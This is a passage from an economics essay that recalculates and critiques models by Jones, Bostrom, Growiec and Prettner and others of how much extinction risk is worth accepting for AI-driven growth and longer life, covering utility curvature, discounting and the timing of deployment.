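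With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the AI should run until the value of a year of life, v(c), rises from 6 to 10. At curvature 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4. Consumption must grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The planner gains little from this gamble. A year of life after success has a utility of 10 instead of 6, but the chance of success is 67%, so the expected utility is 6.7, an improvement of 12%. The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

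At curvature 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. The AI runs for 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. At curvature 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

### A ceiling on what money can buy

When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. At γ = 2, ū is 7 and utility today is 6, so unlimited wealth would make a year of life only 17% better. At γ = 3, it would be 8% better. Income alone therefore could not raise Bostrom's quality ratio above 1.17 or 1.08, far below the 2 and 10 in his tables. Both limits are also below 1.23, the ratio above which discounting brings the best date forward when safety improves by 10% a year.

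Jones's fuller model treats deployment as a now-or-never choice with a single, immediate chance of extinction. Consumption grows by 2% a year without deployment and by 10% with it or, in the extreme case, without limit from the first day. Mortality is 1% a year, and the discount rate, net of births, is also 1%. The table gives the tolerable risk of extinction. Jones does not report a result for 1.5, so that row is calculated from his formula.

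| Curvature in income | 10% growth | Unlimited growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Slides for a later project, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), summarise the growth-only result for curvatures of 2 and 3 as "2% or less". That fits the result for 3 but understates the result for 2 by more than half.

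Unlimited growth adds little at these curvatures because little is left to gain. At curvature 2, an instant jump in utility from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most 14% if consumption would otherwise stay constant. But ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, after discounting, which lowers the maximum risk to 7%.

If curvature is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. This is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility at infinite income, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people two or ten times richer than Americans are now would behave as if their curvature were 1 or 2.

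### Years of life for years of life

The last two columns of the table show what happens if AI also halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% at curvature 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at curvature 3.

Most of that comes from a calculation that does not involve income at all. With mortality and discounting together at 2% a year before deployment and 1.5% after it, the longer life alone justifies a risk of

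1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

This is Bostrom's discounted now-or-never rule at equal quality, with different inputs. Curvature in income barely matters because a deployment that lengthens life risks years to gain years, so the money value of a year cancels out. The notes on Jones's 2023 lecture to Markus' Academy, an online economics series at Princeton, describe the trade as "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. The cancellation assumes that the extra years are worth as much as the ones people already expect, which would not hold with curvature in years of life. Like Bostrom's rule, it also treats a chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people, and Jones grants that many would reject this.

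Bostrom's lifespans strengthen this point. If remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400 and the other inputs stay as Jones has them, longer life alone justifies a risk of 69%. Adding 10% growth raises the figure to 70% at a curvature (γ) of 3, 72% at 2 and 86% close to 1. The choice of γ therefore matters fairly little for someone who expects AI to end ageing, but it almost entirely determines the acceptable risk for someone who expects AI to make people rich without extending their lives.

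Lower discounting widens the gap between the risks these two people would accept. Jones reduces the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%, which gives later generations much more weight. With unlimited growth, curvature 2 and no change in mortality, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. With mortality halved, it rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% is less informative than it looks, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and he chose a discount rate that almost exactly offsets this growth. In a second example he fixes the number of births each year, so doubling life expectancy doubles the population but does not make it keep growing. A planner who does not discount then accepts a risk of at most 50%.

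### Growth without AI, pauses and population

The stopping rule assumes that growth ends when the AI is switched off. Houlden (2024) removed that assumption in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. If consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, running the AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have kept improving. At a curvature of 1.01 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from 31% to 14%. At a curvature of 2 or 3, the planner no longer switches the AI on at all. In Jones's simple model, running the AI for a few years was optimal at those curvatures only because there was no other source of growth.

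Houlden also models a pause that makes the AI safer. He supposes that AI growth is 30% a year and that waiting six months lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises expected welfare by 3.27%. In most of his cases it lowers welfare, by up to about 0.4%, because discounting makes the delayed growth worth less. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the safety gain is the larger of the two. When the planner can choose the length of the pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of waiting, the best pauses in his table include one of 5 years and one of 13, which lower the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27%. These figures are unreliable because, according to an update from August 2025, the code had settled on local optima, and a corrected version finds more cases in which pausing raises welfare.

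In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) changed the treatment of population instead. In Jones's model, AI can lower death rates but cannot affect births. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, a planner who values every additional person equally would accept a 52% risk of extinction, compared with 30% in the original model. With still faster population growth, the planner would accept almost certain extinction. To avoid this, harsimony tried valuing each additional person less than the last. The acceptable risk falls to 36% if a population's value grows with the logarithm of its size, and to 8% if the value levels off faster.

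The 36% figure depends on harsimony's arbitrary choice to set today's population to 1, on the reasoning that shifting a utility function changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the utility of extinction, so the formula values only future growth, not the people alive at the start. With eight billion people in the formula instead, the logarithm is about 23, and faster growth hardly changes it over any period that still matters after discounting. This removes most of the effect of population growth on the tolerable risk.

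### Growth that ends in extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revision of their 2025 paper, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that takes over economic and political decisions and may cause extinction immediately, at a later date or through a danger that builds up gradually. Their main case assumes a curvature in income of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year with AI, compared with 1.75% without it. They find a tolerable risk of immediate extinction of 0.28% (misprinted once in the paper as 0.0028%). With a curvature of 1, the tolerable risk is 45%.

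They also consider an AI that brings rapid growth and is certain to kill everyone at a known later date. Without discounting, a planner would never accept this AI, because a future without end is worth more than any finite one. With a positive discount rate, a planner may accept it if extinction comes late enough. The minimum delay between takeover and extinction is 196 years in the main case, 42 years at curvature 1 and 379 years at curvature 2.

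The 196 years and the 0.28% express the same result. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 accounts for about 0.28% of the value of the future, so giving it up is as bad as an immediate 0.28% chance of losing everything. At 0.2%, the planner would require more than 3,500 years. This is better evidence against discounting the welfare of later generations than for building such an AI.

The 0.28% figure itself deserves little weight, because it depends on an implausible assumption about life today. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence and measure consumption as a multiple of that level. Unlike Jones, they do not check the result against what people pay to avoid risks of death. Their tables match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would put subsistence at around a dollar a year for someone in a rich country. At a curvature of 1.5, this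 means people today already enjoy 99.5% of the utility that money could ever provide, and a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, with the rest of the main case unchanged, the tolerable risk is about 16% and the planner accepts certain extinction after only 63 years.

The same assumption affects their other results. With a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, for example, their planner tolerates at most a 1.2% chance of extinction 50 years later. If the danger keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

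Their calculations at curvature 1 are less sensitive to this problem, because a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption. In this case, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to have no AI, so being willing to take a gamble is compatible with giving up a lot of consumption to make it safer.

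### Safety as a luxury good

Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that longer life is a luxury good, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. They reasoned that each further purchase adds less to a rich person's life, while an extra year gives them more time to enjoy everything else. In Jones's AI model, doubling an average American's consumption raises the value of a year of life from about $240,000 to just over $1 million at curvature 2, but only to about $535,000 at curvature 1.

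Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell applied this idea to extinction. In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value survival more and move resources into safety, so the risk first rises and then declines. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's 2025 version has a demanding condition for lasting survival. The share of output that people consume must fall towards zero fast enough.

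The argument makes growth before deployment look more useful, since a richer society would spend more on making AI safe and would accept less risk for further growth. At curvature 2, unlimited growth from AI justifies a 7.1% risk at today's consumption but only 3.6% at twice that level, which 2% annual growth would reach in 35 years.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth and should accept more risk for it. At curvature 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. If the AI's yearly risk is 2%, the average American would not run it, while this person would run it for more than five years.

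### Evidence on curvature, and new goods

Growiec and Prettner consider curvatures between 0.7 and 2 and call 1.5 realistic, and harsimony also gives a figure of about 1.5. The studies behind such numbers disagree widely, including two that Growiec and Prettner cite. Raj Chetty's *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006) found an average curvature of about 1 from evidence on how people change their working hours when their pay changes. Robert Hall's *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988) found that people hardly shift their spending over time in response to interest rates, which implies a curvature of 10 or more. With a curvature of 10, Jones's model with 10% growth and no change in mortality gives a tolerable risk below 0.2%.

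These studies measure different things. CRRA utility uses one parameter for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time, but people could easily dislike one strongly and the other mildly. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this problem and suggest a more general formula that separates the two. Neither kind of study measures how people trade income against the risk of death, which is the trade in Jones's model.

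There is evidence on that trade, because each curvature implies a different relationship between income and the value of a life. For someone with average American consumption, the value of a life should rise by about 1.2% at curvature 1, and 2.2% at curvature 2, when consumption rises by 1%. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated a rise of 0.5% to 0.7% within the United States and slightly over 1% in other countries. These estimates are rough because richer and poorer workers differ in many ways besides income, but they fit a curvature near 1 better than one of 2. On this evidence, Jones's low figures for growth alone may be too cautious.

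None of this evidence shows how people would value incomes fifty times higher than today's. Houlden reports in a footnote that Trammell has objected that a fixed ceiling on utility ignores new products. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics, so the best life money could buy was worse than it is now. An AI that invents new goods might raise the ceiling as well as move people closer to it.

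Even a small rise in the ceiling would affect the tolerable risk. At curvature 2, with unlimited growth and no change in mortality, raising the ceiling from 7 to 8 increases the tolerable risk from 7% to 19%, and doubling it to 14 increases the risk to 54%. These figures assume that nobody would invent such goods without AI. If ordinary research would produce many of them later, extinction would destroy those benefits too, and the tolerable risk would be lower. Some of the most valuable new goods would be medicines, and a modeller who has already included lower mortality should not count the extra years of life twice.

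## Choosing how fast extra years of life lose value

Suppose a healthy 33-year-old who can expect 40 more good years is offered a coin flip that doubles them to 80 on heads and kills her at once on tails. If every year counts equally, the bet is worth exactly what she already has, and adding one year to the heads outcome should make her accept. Bostrom expects few people to take the original bet, and thinks they might refuse it even with an extra year or $10,000 added.

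Refusing the coin flip conflicts with every calculation so far that added up years of life. *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) showed that the standard QALY sum follows from a single condition, risk neutrality over years of life in every state of health. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent to the coin flip. The tolerable risk of 97% applies to such a person, and probably to very few others.

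Someone might refuse the coin flip because the second 40 years would add less to her life than the first 40, or because she dislikes risking what she has, whatever the later years are worth. A single curvature parameter covers both reasons, as it did for income. But even with no curvature, a person would refuse if she discounted the future at 3% a year, which makes the second 40 years worth only 30% as much as the first. So would someone who expected to spend those years frail. Bostrom's model has separate terms for impatience and quality of life, so the coin flip measures curvature only if the person answering ignores both.

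We also learn little from a refusal about how strong the curvature is, because under the formula Bostrom uses, a curvature of only 0.02 is enough for her to turn down the bonus year. It would be more informative to ask how large a chance of immediate death she would accept to double her remaining years.

### Bostrom's two formulas

Bostrom's main formula is CRRA utility, applied to years of life instead of income:

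u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

Here x is a person's remaining QALYs after discounting, and the curvature γ sets how fast extra years of life lose value. When γ is zero, the formula reduces to the plain sum. Bostrom uses 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 as low, medium and high values. At 0.26, doubling x raises utility by 67%, so a person would accept at most a 40% chance of death to double x.

Each possible deployment date t now has two outcomes. If deployment kills everyone, only the life before it counts:

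x_fail = q0/(m0 + ρ) × (1 − e^(−(m0+ρ)t)).

If deployment succeeds, the life after it counts too:

x_success = x_fail + e^(−(m0+ρ)t) × q1/(m1 + ρ).

The best deployment date t is the one with the highest expected utility, P(t) × u(x_fail) + (1 − P(t)) × u(x_success), where P(t) is the probability of catastrophe if AI is deployed on that date. Unlike the earlier timing rule, this one can't be solved with a simple formula, so Bostrom finds the best dates numerically.

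As a check, he also tries CARA utility:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ.

Curvature is the same for short and long lives under CRRA, but under CARA it is κx, which grows with the length of the life. Bostrom sets κ at about 0.004 so that both formulas have a curvature of 0.26 at 65.1 discounted QALYs, the value of life after an immediate success at a 3% discount rate and a quality ratio of 2.

The table uses the same discount rate and quality ratio. The waiting times are Bostrom's and assume safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%. The last column applies his formulas to the now-or-never comparison, which he does not calculate with curvature.

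| Utility over years of life | Best wait | Catastrophe probability at deployment | Tolerable risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curvature | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| CRRA, 0.15 | 7.7 years | 22% | 66% |
| CRRA, 0.26 | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |
| CRRA, 0.35 | 9.0 years | 19% | 56% |
| CARA, κ = 0.004 | 7.4 years | 23% | 69% |

Under CRRA utility, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice is 1 − (18.2/65.1)^(1−γ), where 18.2 is the discounted value of life without AI and 65.1 is the value if AI succeeds. Raising γ from 0 to 0.26 lowers this risk by 11 percentage points but lengthens the wait by less than two years. The timing changes less because a person who waits still takes the gamble eventually, at better odds.

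Curvature this mild does little to answer the objection that the 97% figure is absurd. With no discounting and equal quality of life, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the figure to 93%, and 0.35 lowers it to 90%.

CARA looks gentler than CRRA in the table because of where Bostrom matched the two formulas. With κ at 0.004, CARA's curvature reaches 0.26 only at the top of the range. At 18 QALYs, the value of an ordinary remaining life, it is about 0.07. Matching the formulas at 18 QALYs instead requires a κ of 0.0143, which gives a tolerable risk of 62%, close to the CRRA figure, and a best wait of 9.2 years, longer than in any row of the table. Bostrom warns that CARA can be much more cautious than CRRA when the prize is very large, but it can also be more cautious in his standard case, so his check is less reassuring than it seems.

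CRRA also behaves strangely for very short spans of remaining life. The first moments have unlimited marginal value, so deploying at once is never strictly optimal. With a starting risk of 5% and 10% safety progress, the optimal wait is about 24 minutes, which Bostrom's tables list as immediate deployment. But with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of only 0.1% a year, the optimal wait is 1.9 years at a curvature of 0.26 and 4.4 years at 0.35. The risk hardly falls in that time, and the reason to wait is to secure some life before taking it. Under CARA, where marginal value stays finite near zero, immediate deployment is optimal.

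### Where the curvature values come from

Doctor (2004) noted in the *Journal of Health Economics* that tests had mostly contradicted the assumptions behind QALYs. Many such tests are weak because researchers who infer the curvature of utility over life years from choices between gambles usually assume that people weigh probabilities correctly. Someone who gives a small chance of death too much weight will then seem to care little about her later years.

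Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), in *The Validity of QALYs under Nonexpected Utility*, designed tests that do not depend on this assumption and found that extra years still lost value as lives got longer. This is good evidence that the curvature is real, although it doesn't show how much to expect over centuries.

Abellán-Perpiñán and Pinto-Prades (2006), in *Towards a better QALY model*, instead used time trade-off questions, in which people say how many years in full health would be just as good as a longer period in a worse state. They used the answers to value 43 chronic health states, each described by the standard EQ-5D questionnaire. Then they tried to predict people's answers about lives in which health changes over time. A power formula, the same as CRRA, predicted those answers clearly better than a straight line or an exponential formula like CARA.

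The best exponent was 0.65, which means a curvature of 0.35. Bostrom cites this research to support his choice of formula, but 0.35 is his high value. The blog Healthcare Economist reports a milder estimate from Bleichrodt, an exponent of about 0.75, which gives a curvature close to Bostrom's medium value. If the predictive test is the best evidence available, the 56% in the table is a better central estimate than the 61%.

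Time trade-off questions contain no gamble, however, so they can show that a person values later years less, but not how she feels about risking her life to get them. Someone whose answers give a curvature of 0.35 might still refuse a 20% chance of death in exchange for twice as many years, even though under the formula she should accept any risk up to 36%. Whether a planner should respect the extra caution depends on its source. If she overestimates how likely a 20% risk is to kill her, the planner has a reason to correct for it. If she cares a great deal about not losing what she has, ignoring her caution would replace her attitude to risk with someone else's.

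Bleichrodt and Pinto also found support for treating quality and length of life as separable. In the version that Healthcare Economist describes, the value of a life is a weight for its quality multiplied by its length raised to a power. Bostrom instead multiplies quality by length and raises the product to a power. At a curvature of 0.26 (a power of 0.74), doubling the quality of a life therefore makes it only 1.67 times as valuable.

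In the now-or-never comparison, applying the curve only to discounted length raises the tolerable risk from 61% to 67% at a quality ratio of 2, and from 88% to 94% at a quality ratio of 10. The 94% figure is almost the same as with no curvature. Each further improvement in quality may also add less value, but a modeller who based the quality ratio on the value of extra income has already allowed for that.

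### When immediate death becomes infinitely bad

Bostrom's formula needs changing for curvatures of 1 or more, because the tolerable risk of immediate death falls to zero. Suppose a person risks 40 remaining years for a chance at 1,400 of equal quality, without discounting. The tolerable risk is 83% at a curvature of 0.5, 30% at 0.9 and 3.5% at 0.99. At 1, CRRA utility becomes the logarithm of remaining years, which is minus infinity for someone who dies today. Utility at zero years is also minus infinity at every curvature above 1. In all these cases, even a one-in-a-billion chance of immediate death outweighs any finite gain.

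Nobody lives by this view, because a person who did could never cross a road, even to collect lottery winnings. The problem comes from measuring life from the present moment, which makes death at 33 the same as never having lived.

Comparing deployment dates hides the problem. With the inputs from the first table, the best wait is about 13 years at a curvature of 1 and about 18 years at a curvature of 2. The infinite loss disappears because a person who dies in a failed deployment 13 years from now will have lived those 13 years, and the comparison counts them. But if she measures only her remaining life when the day comes, dying that day is infinitely bad again, and she will refuse to go ahead.

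A mild form of this also affects Bostrom's medium case. Starting from a 50% risk, the plan is to deploy when the risk falls to about 21%, yet Bostrom's tables give a further wait of 1.1 years for someone who starts at 20%. People who made a new plan every year would deploy after about 9.9 years instead of 8.4. Under the basic timing rule, recalculating always gave the same date.

Applying the curve to the whole lifespan, including the years already lived, removes both problems for an adult. If the 33-year-old dies today, she has had 33 years of life. Without AI she will have had 73, and after a successful deployment 1,433. The tolerable risk is then

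[u(1,433) − u(73)]/[u(1,433) − u(33)].

At a curvature of 2, utility is −1/x, and the formula gives

(1/73 − 1/1,433)/(1/33 − 1/1,433) ≈ 44%.

Bostrom does not consider this version. The tolerable risk is 79% at a curvature of 1 and 20% at a curvature of 3. Curvature above 1 also caps the value of a longer life, as it did for income. At a curvature of 2, living forever would raise the tolerable risk only from 44% to 45%.

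The whole-lifespan version has problems too. It makes the tolerable risk depend on years already lived, which nobody can change. At a curvature of 2, a 20-year-old with 40 years left would tolerate a 32% risk and a 60-year-old with 40 years left would tolerate 58%, although both stand to lose and gain the same number of years. For very young children, the old problem almost returns. A one-year-old with 72 years ahead of her would have a tolerable risk of 1.3%, and a newborn's would be zero. An average over a population that includes infants would therefore mainly reflect their interests, and an artefact of the formula near zero seems a poor reason to give them that much weight.

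Still, adults do not usually regard death at 33 as equivalent to never having been born. For adult decisions, the whole-lifespan version seems better at representing strong risk aversion. Bostrom's version is usable if curvature stays well below 1.

### Stretching decades to centuries

The health studies don't show which version to use for a life of 1,400 years, because their questions concern lifespans people can picture, and 1,400 years is 35 times the ordinary remaining life. CRRA over remaining years extends the pattern by assuming that every doubling justifies the same risk, so going from 700 years to 1,400 justifies as large a risk as going from 40 to 80. Since 1,400 is just over five doublings of 40, a person who accepts a 20% risk for one doubling should accept a 68% risk to go from 40 years to 1,400.

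Other curves fit the same attitude to one doubling of remaining years of life but give very different results for five doublings. The table uses the 33-year-old with 40 years left, ignores discounting and changes in quality of life, and treats each lifespan as certain. Each row starts from the largest risk of death she would accept to live 80 more years instead of 40. The other columns give the largest risk she would accept for a chance at 1,400 more years.

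| Risk accepted to double remaining life | CRRA, remaining years | CRRA, whole lifespan | CARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% | 88% | 67% |
| 30% | 84% | 65% | 43% |
| 20% | 68% | 37% | 25% |
| 10% | 42% | 15% | 11% |

If she accepts a 20% risk to double her remaining life, the risk she would accept for 1,400 years could range from 25% to 68%, depending on the formula. By construction, all three formulas give the same result for the 80-year life and differ only for longer lives. CARA gives the lowest figures because it implies that the value of extra years levels off within a few centuries.

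The table also shows that a curvature value is meaningless unless we know whether it applies to remaining years or the whole lifespan. A person who would accept up to a 40% risk of death to double her remaining years has a curvature of 0.26 over remaining years, but about 0.69 over her whole lifespan. Using 0.26 in the whole-lifespan formula would understate her caution. A curvature of 2 over the whole lifespan is less extreme than it sounds, since it describes a person who would accept up to a 23% chance of death to double her remaining years.

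The finding that a power formula predicts better than an exponential one supports the first column over the last, but only within the range people were asked about. Even within that range, constant curvature is doubtful. Healthcare Economist cites a 1988 experiment by Miyamoto and Eraker in which about a quarter of the subjects, when faced with a short life, would not give up any time for better health. If attitudes change between short and ordinary lives, they may well change again for very long ones.

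Philosophy offers one reason to expect a sharper decline. In a 1973 essay on immortality, Bernard Williams argued that a person with a settled character would eventually exhaust everything that gave her reasons to go on. If her character changed enough to prevent this, he doubted that the later life would be one she could now hope for as her own. That would favour something closer to the CARA column. But Williams was writing about endless life, and boredom might take 10,000 years to set in. The first 1,400 could lose hardly any value at all. (A stronger claim, that life beyond about seventy adds little, raises separate questions about fairness between ages.)

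The coin-flip question is therefore a better starting point than a curvature taken from the health literature. A modeller can ask what risk people would accept to double a healthy life, then run the model with several formulas that fit the answer. The spread of results across a row is a reasonable measure of the uncertainty about the value of the later centuries.

### Discounting first

Bostrom discounts years of life before he applies the curve. With a quality ratio of 2, a successful deployment offers 70 times as many QALYs as an ordinary remaining life. Discounting at 3% reduces that to 3.6 times, and a curvature of 0.26 then reduces it to 2.6. If he applied the curve to undiscounted years, a successful deployment would still be worth 23 times an ordinary remaining life, and the tolerable risk would be 96% instead of 61%. Most of the caution in his "diminishing marginal utility" results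 therefore comes from the discount rate.

A person can both be impatient and get diminishing returns from extra years of life. Because extra years also come later, a study that asks people to compare longer and shorter lives measures both attitudes together. Suppose someone attaches 60% of the value of a 20-year life to its first ten years. She could have a curvature of 0.26 and no impatience, or a discount rate of 4% and no curvature. If she instead attached 60% of the value of a 40-year life to its first 20 years, the same curvature would fit, but the discount rate would have to be 2%.

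For CARA, the overlap between diminishing value and time discounting is exact. The value of T certain years discounted at a rate ρ is (1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ, which is the CARA formula with ρ in place of κ. Researchers could therefore attribute the same numbers to either diminishing value or time preference.

The exponents that Bostrom uses come from a model in which value depends on a power of undiscounted length of life, so they probably already include some impatience. Adding a 3% discount rate would then count that impatience twice, just as adding mortality to the discount rate counted the risk of death twice. A modeller who takes curvature from these studies should set pure time preference to zero, or use a study that estimates curvature and time preference together.

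### Averaging first

Bostrom also makes a less obvious error by averaging over the chance of survival before he applies the curve. Under the plan to deploy after 8.4 years, about 19% of people die of other causes before deployment. If deployment succeeds, those who survive the wait get about 58 discounted QALYs on average, while those who die during it get at most 7.4. Bostrom takes the utility of the average across both groups, which is 48.

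Nobody in the second group lives a 48-QALY life. The calculation averages over their different outcomes, so it assumes people are averse to dying in a failed deployment but indifferent to the risk of dying before the deployment date. Someone who dies of a heart attack the year before deployment loses the same future as someone who dies in a catastrophe on the day, and a person who is averse to risking her life should be averse to both. Leaving out aversion to the earlier risk makes waiting look safer than it is.

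The correct order is to calculate the utility of each possible life and then average. In Bostrom's medium case, this shortens the best wait from 8.4 years to 7.6. The wait without curvature is 6.7 years, so averaging before calculating utility accounts for almost half of the delay that he attributes to diminishing value. The now-or-never figure rises only from 61% to 62%, because nobody has to survive a wait to benefit from immediate deployment.

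Using the correct order of calculation matters more without discounting, because a person who dies early could miss a much longer life. With a quality ratio of 2 and no discounting, raising curvature from zero to 0.26 would lengthen the best wait from 9.2 years to about 11.5 under Bostrom's order. Nearly all of that increase is spurious, because when the gain is this large, the best date depends almost entirely on the chance of getting it, as in the basic timing rule.

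## Working out who gains from an earlier or later date

The timing rule depends on the chance of dying before deployment, which is far higher for some people than for others. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure. He doesn't calculate how much earlier, but his formulas can be used to do so.

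### Years left to live

The simplest method is to keep the timing rule and change background mortality, so that someone with 60 years left to live has a yearly death rate of 1/60. The table uses this method, with safety progress of 10% a year, no discounting and equal quality of life before and after deployment.

| Years left | Threshold at which waiting stops paying | Wait from a 50% start | Tolerable risk, now or never |
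|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years | 95.7% |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years | 97.1% |
| 20 | 32% | 4.3 years | 98.6% |
| 9 | 51% | none | 99.4% |
| 1 | 90% | none | 99.9% |

The last column barely changes, so people of different ages have almost no disagreement about whether to deploy transformative AI at some point, but they do disagree about when. Someone with a year left to live will probably die before safety research makes much progress, and she would lose little if deployment failed. Someone with 60 years left can wait a decade for the research at a small risk to herself.

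Bostrom also lists people with higher discount rates among those who should want an earlier date, but in his model this is true only if life after deployment is sufficiently better than life now.

### Quality of life now

A person whose life is bad loses less if deployment fails, and each year of waiting is worth less to her. In the model, she has a higher quality ratio, meaning that life after deployment would be better relative to her life now. If she doesn't discount the future, this barely changes the best date. With 40 years left and a starting risk of 50%, she should wait 9.2 years if the ratio is 2 and 9.1 years if it is 10.

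Present misery matters more if people discount the future. At a 3% discount rate, the two waits are 6.7 and 4.1 years. It also matters more if AI lengthens life only a little. If a successful deployment gives people 60 more years instead of 40, the undiscounted waits are 12.9 and 9.8 years.

Illness can therefore affect the best date much more by shortening a patient's life than by lowering its quality. If she doesn't discount, chronic pain that leaves her life expectancy unchanged hardly moves the date. In the table above, a heart condition that leaves her nine years to live removes any reason to wait.

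Jones's income formula gives a rough quality ratio for people at different incomes. Suppose success would give everyone ten times the consumption of an average American today. With a curvature in income of 1, life would become 1.4 times as good for the average American and 2.2 times as good for someone who now lives on a tenth as much. If both have 40 years left and discount at 3%, the best wait is 8.5 years for the American and 6.3 years for the poorer person.

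The same exercise fails at a curvature of 2. Jones fitted his formula to American data, and at that curvature it implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, has a life worse than death. Billions of people consume less than that, and few of them would describe their lives that way. A modeller who wants to compare rich and poor people needs a curvature close to 1, or a separate estimate for poor countries.

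### Testing the constant death rate

These waits are all calculated as if a person's chance of dying were the same every year. For the world as a whole, Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into an annual death rate of 2.5%, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population.

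The two figures are compatible because most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths will come decades from now. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but moves many of those deaths into the years before deployment.

This is harmless in the undiscounted now-or-never comparison, which uses only the average, but it matters a great deal in the timing rule. The lives lost to a short delay are those of people who die during it, so m0 should be the death rate at that time. If m0 is 0.76% instead of 2.5%, the threshold at 10% progress falls from 19% to 6%, and the wait from a 50% start grows from 9.4 years to 20.

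Twenty years is too long, however, because the death rate will rise from 0.76%. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, so the group gets older every year. A full calculation would use the United Nations life tables for each country, but two of his figures are enough for a rough version. If the death rate starts at 0.76%, rises by a steady percentage each year, and leaves people another 40 years to live on average, it has to rise by about 3.7% a year.

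| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Wait, constant 2.5% | Wait, constant 0.76% | Wait, rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 20.0 years | 14.8 years |
| 20%, 10% progress | 8 months | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 1% progress | none | 25.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 50%, 50% progress | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 5.4 years |

In the first row, people should deploy when the risk has fallen to about 10%, roughly half the original threshold. The result depends little on the exact curve. If people have 45 years left on average, which is probably more accurate, the death rate rises by 2.9% a year and the wait is 15.7 years.

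The second row changes most. With a constant rate, waiting adds less than a year to life expectancy. With a rising rate, deploying at once still gives 1,120 expected years, but waiting 8.4 years gives about 1,200. Using the wrong date loses less in the first row, where deploying after 9.4 years instead of 14.8 loses about 37 expected years out of 1,093.

Commenters on Bostrom's paper argued at length about future generations but seem not to have questioned this assumption. One of them did complain that the paper takes the viewpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". He was objecting to the neglect of other routes to longer life, but the description also fits the mortality figure. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying within the year, which is typical of someone with about 14 years left to live.

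The correction matters less in the fuller version of the model, where safety progress slows soon after the finished system exists. Bostrom reran that version with the death rate already at 0.07% during the pause. In a scenario where the system is available immediately and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. In a similar scenario where the system is ten years away, it grows only from 1.3 years to 1.5. The true death rate lies between 0.07% and 2.5%, so the right pause in each scenario probably lies between the two lengths given.

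### Individuals whose death rates rise

An individual adult's death rate roughly doubles every eight years, a much faster rise than in the average rate for the whole group. The next table assumes each person's death rate rises this way, starting from a level that gives them the stated number of years left. The second column gives the highest risk at which that person should want deployment today.

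| Years left | Risk at which to deploy today | Wait from a 50% start, constant rate | Wait from a 50% start, rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 12.7 years | 29 years |
| 40 | 0.9% | 9.4 years | 19 years |
| 20 | 10% | 4.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 9 | 35% | none | 2.3 years |
| 1 | 90% | none | none |

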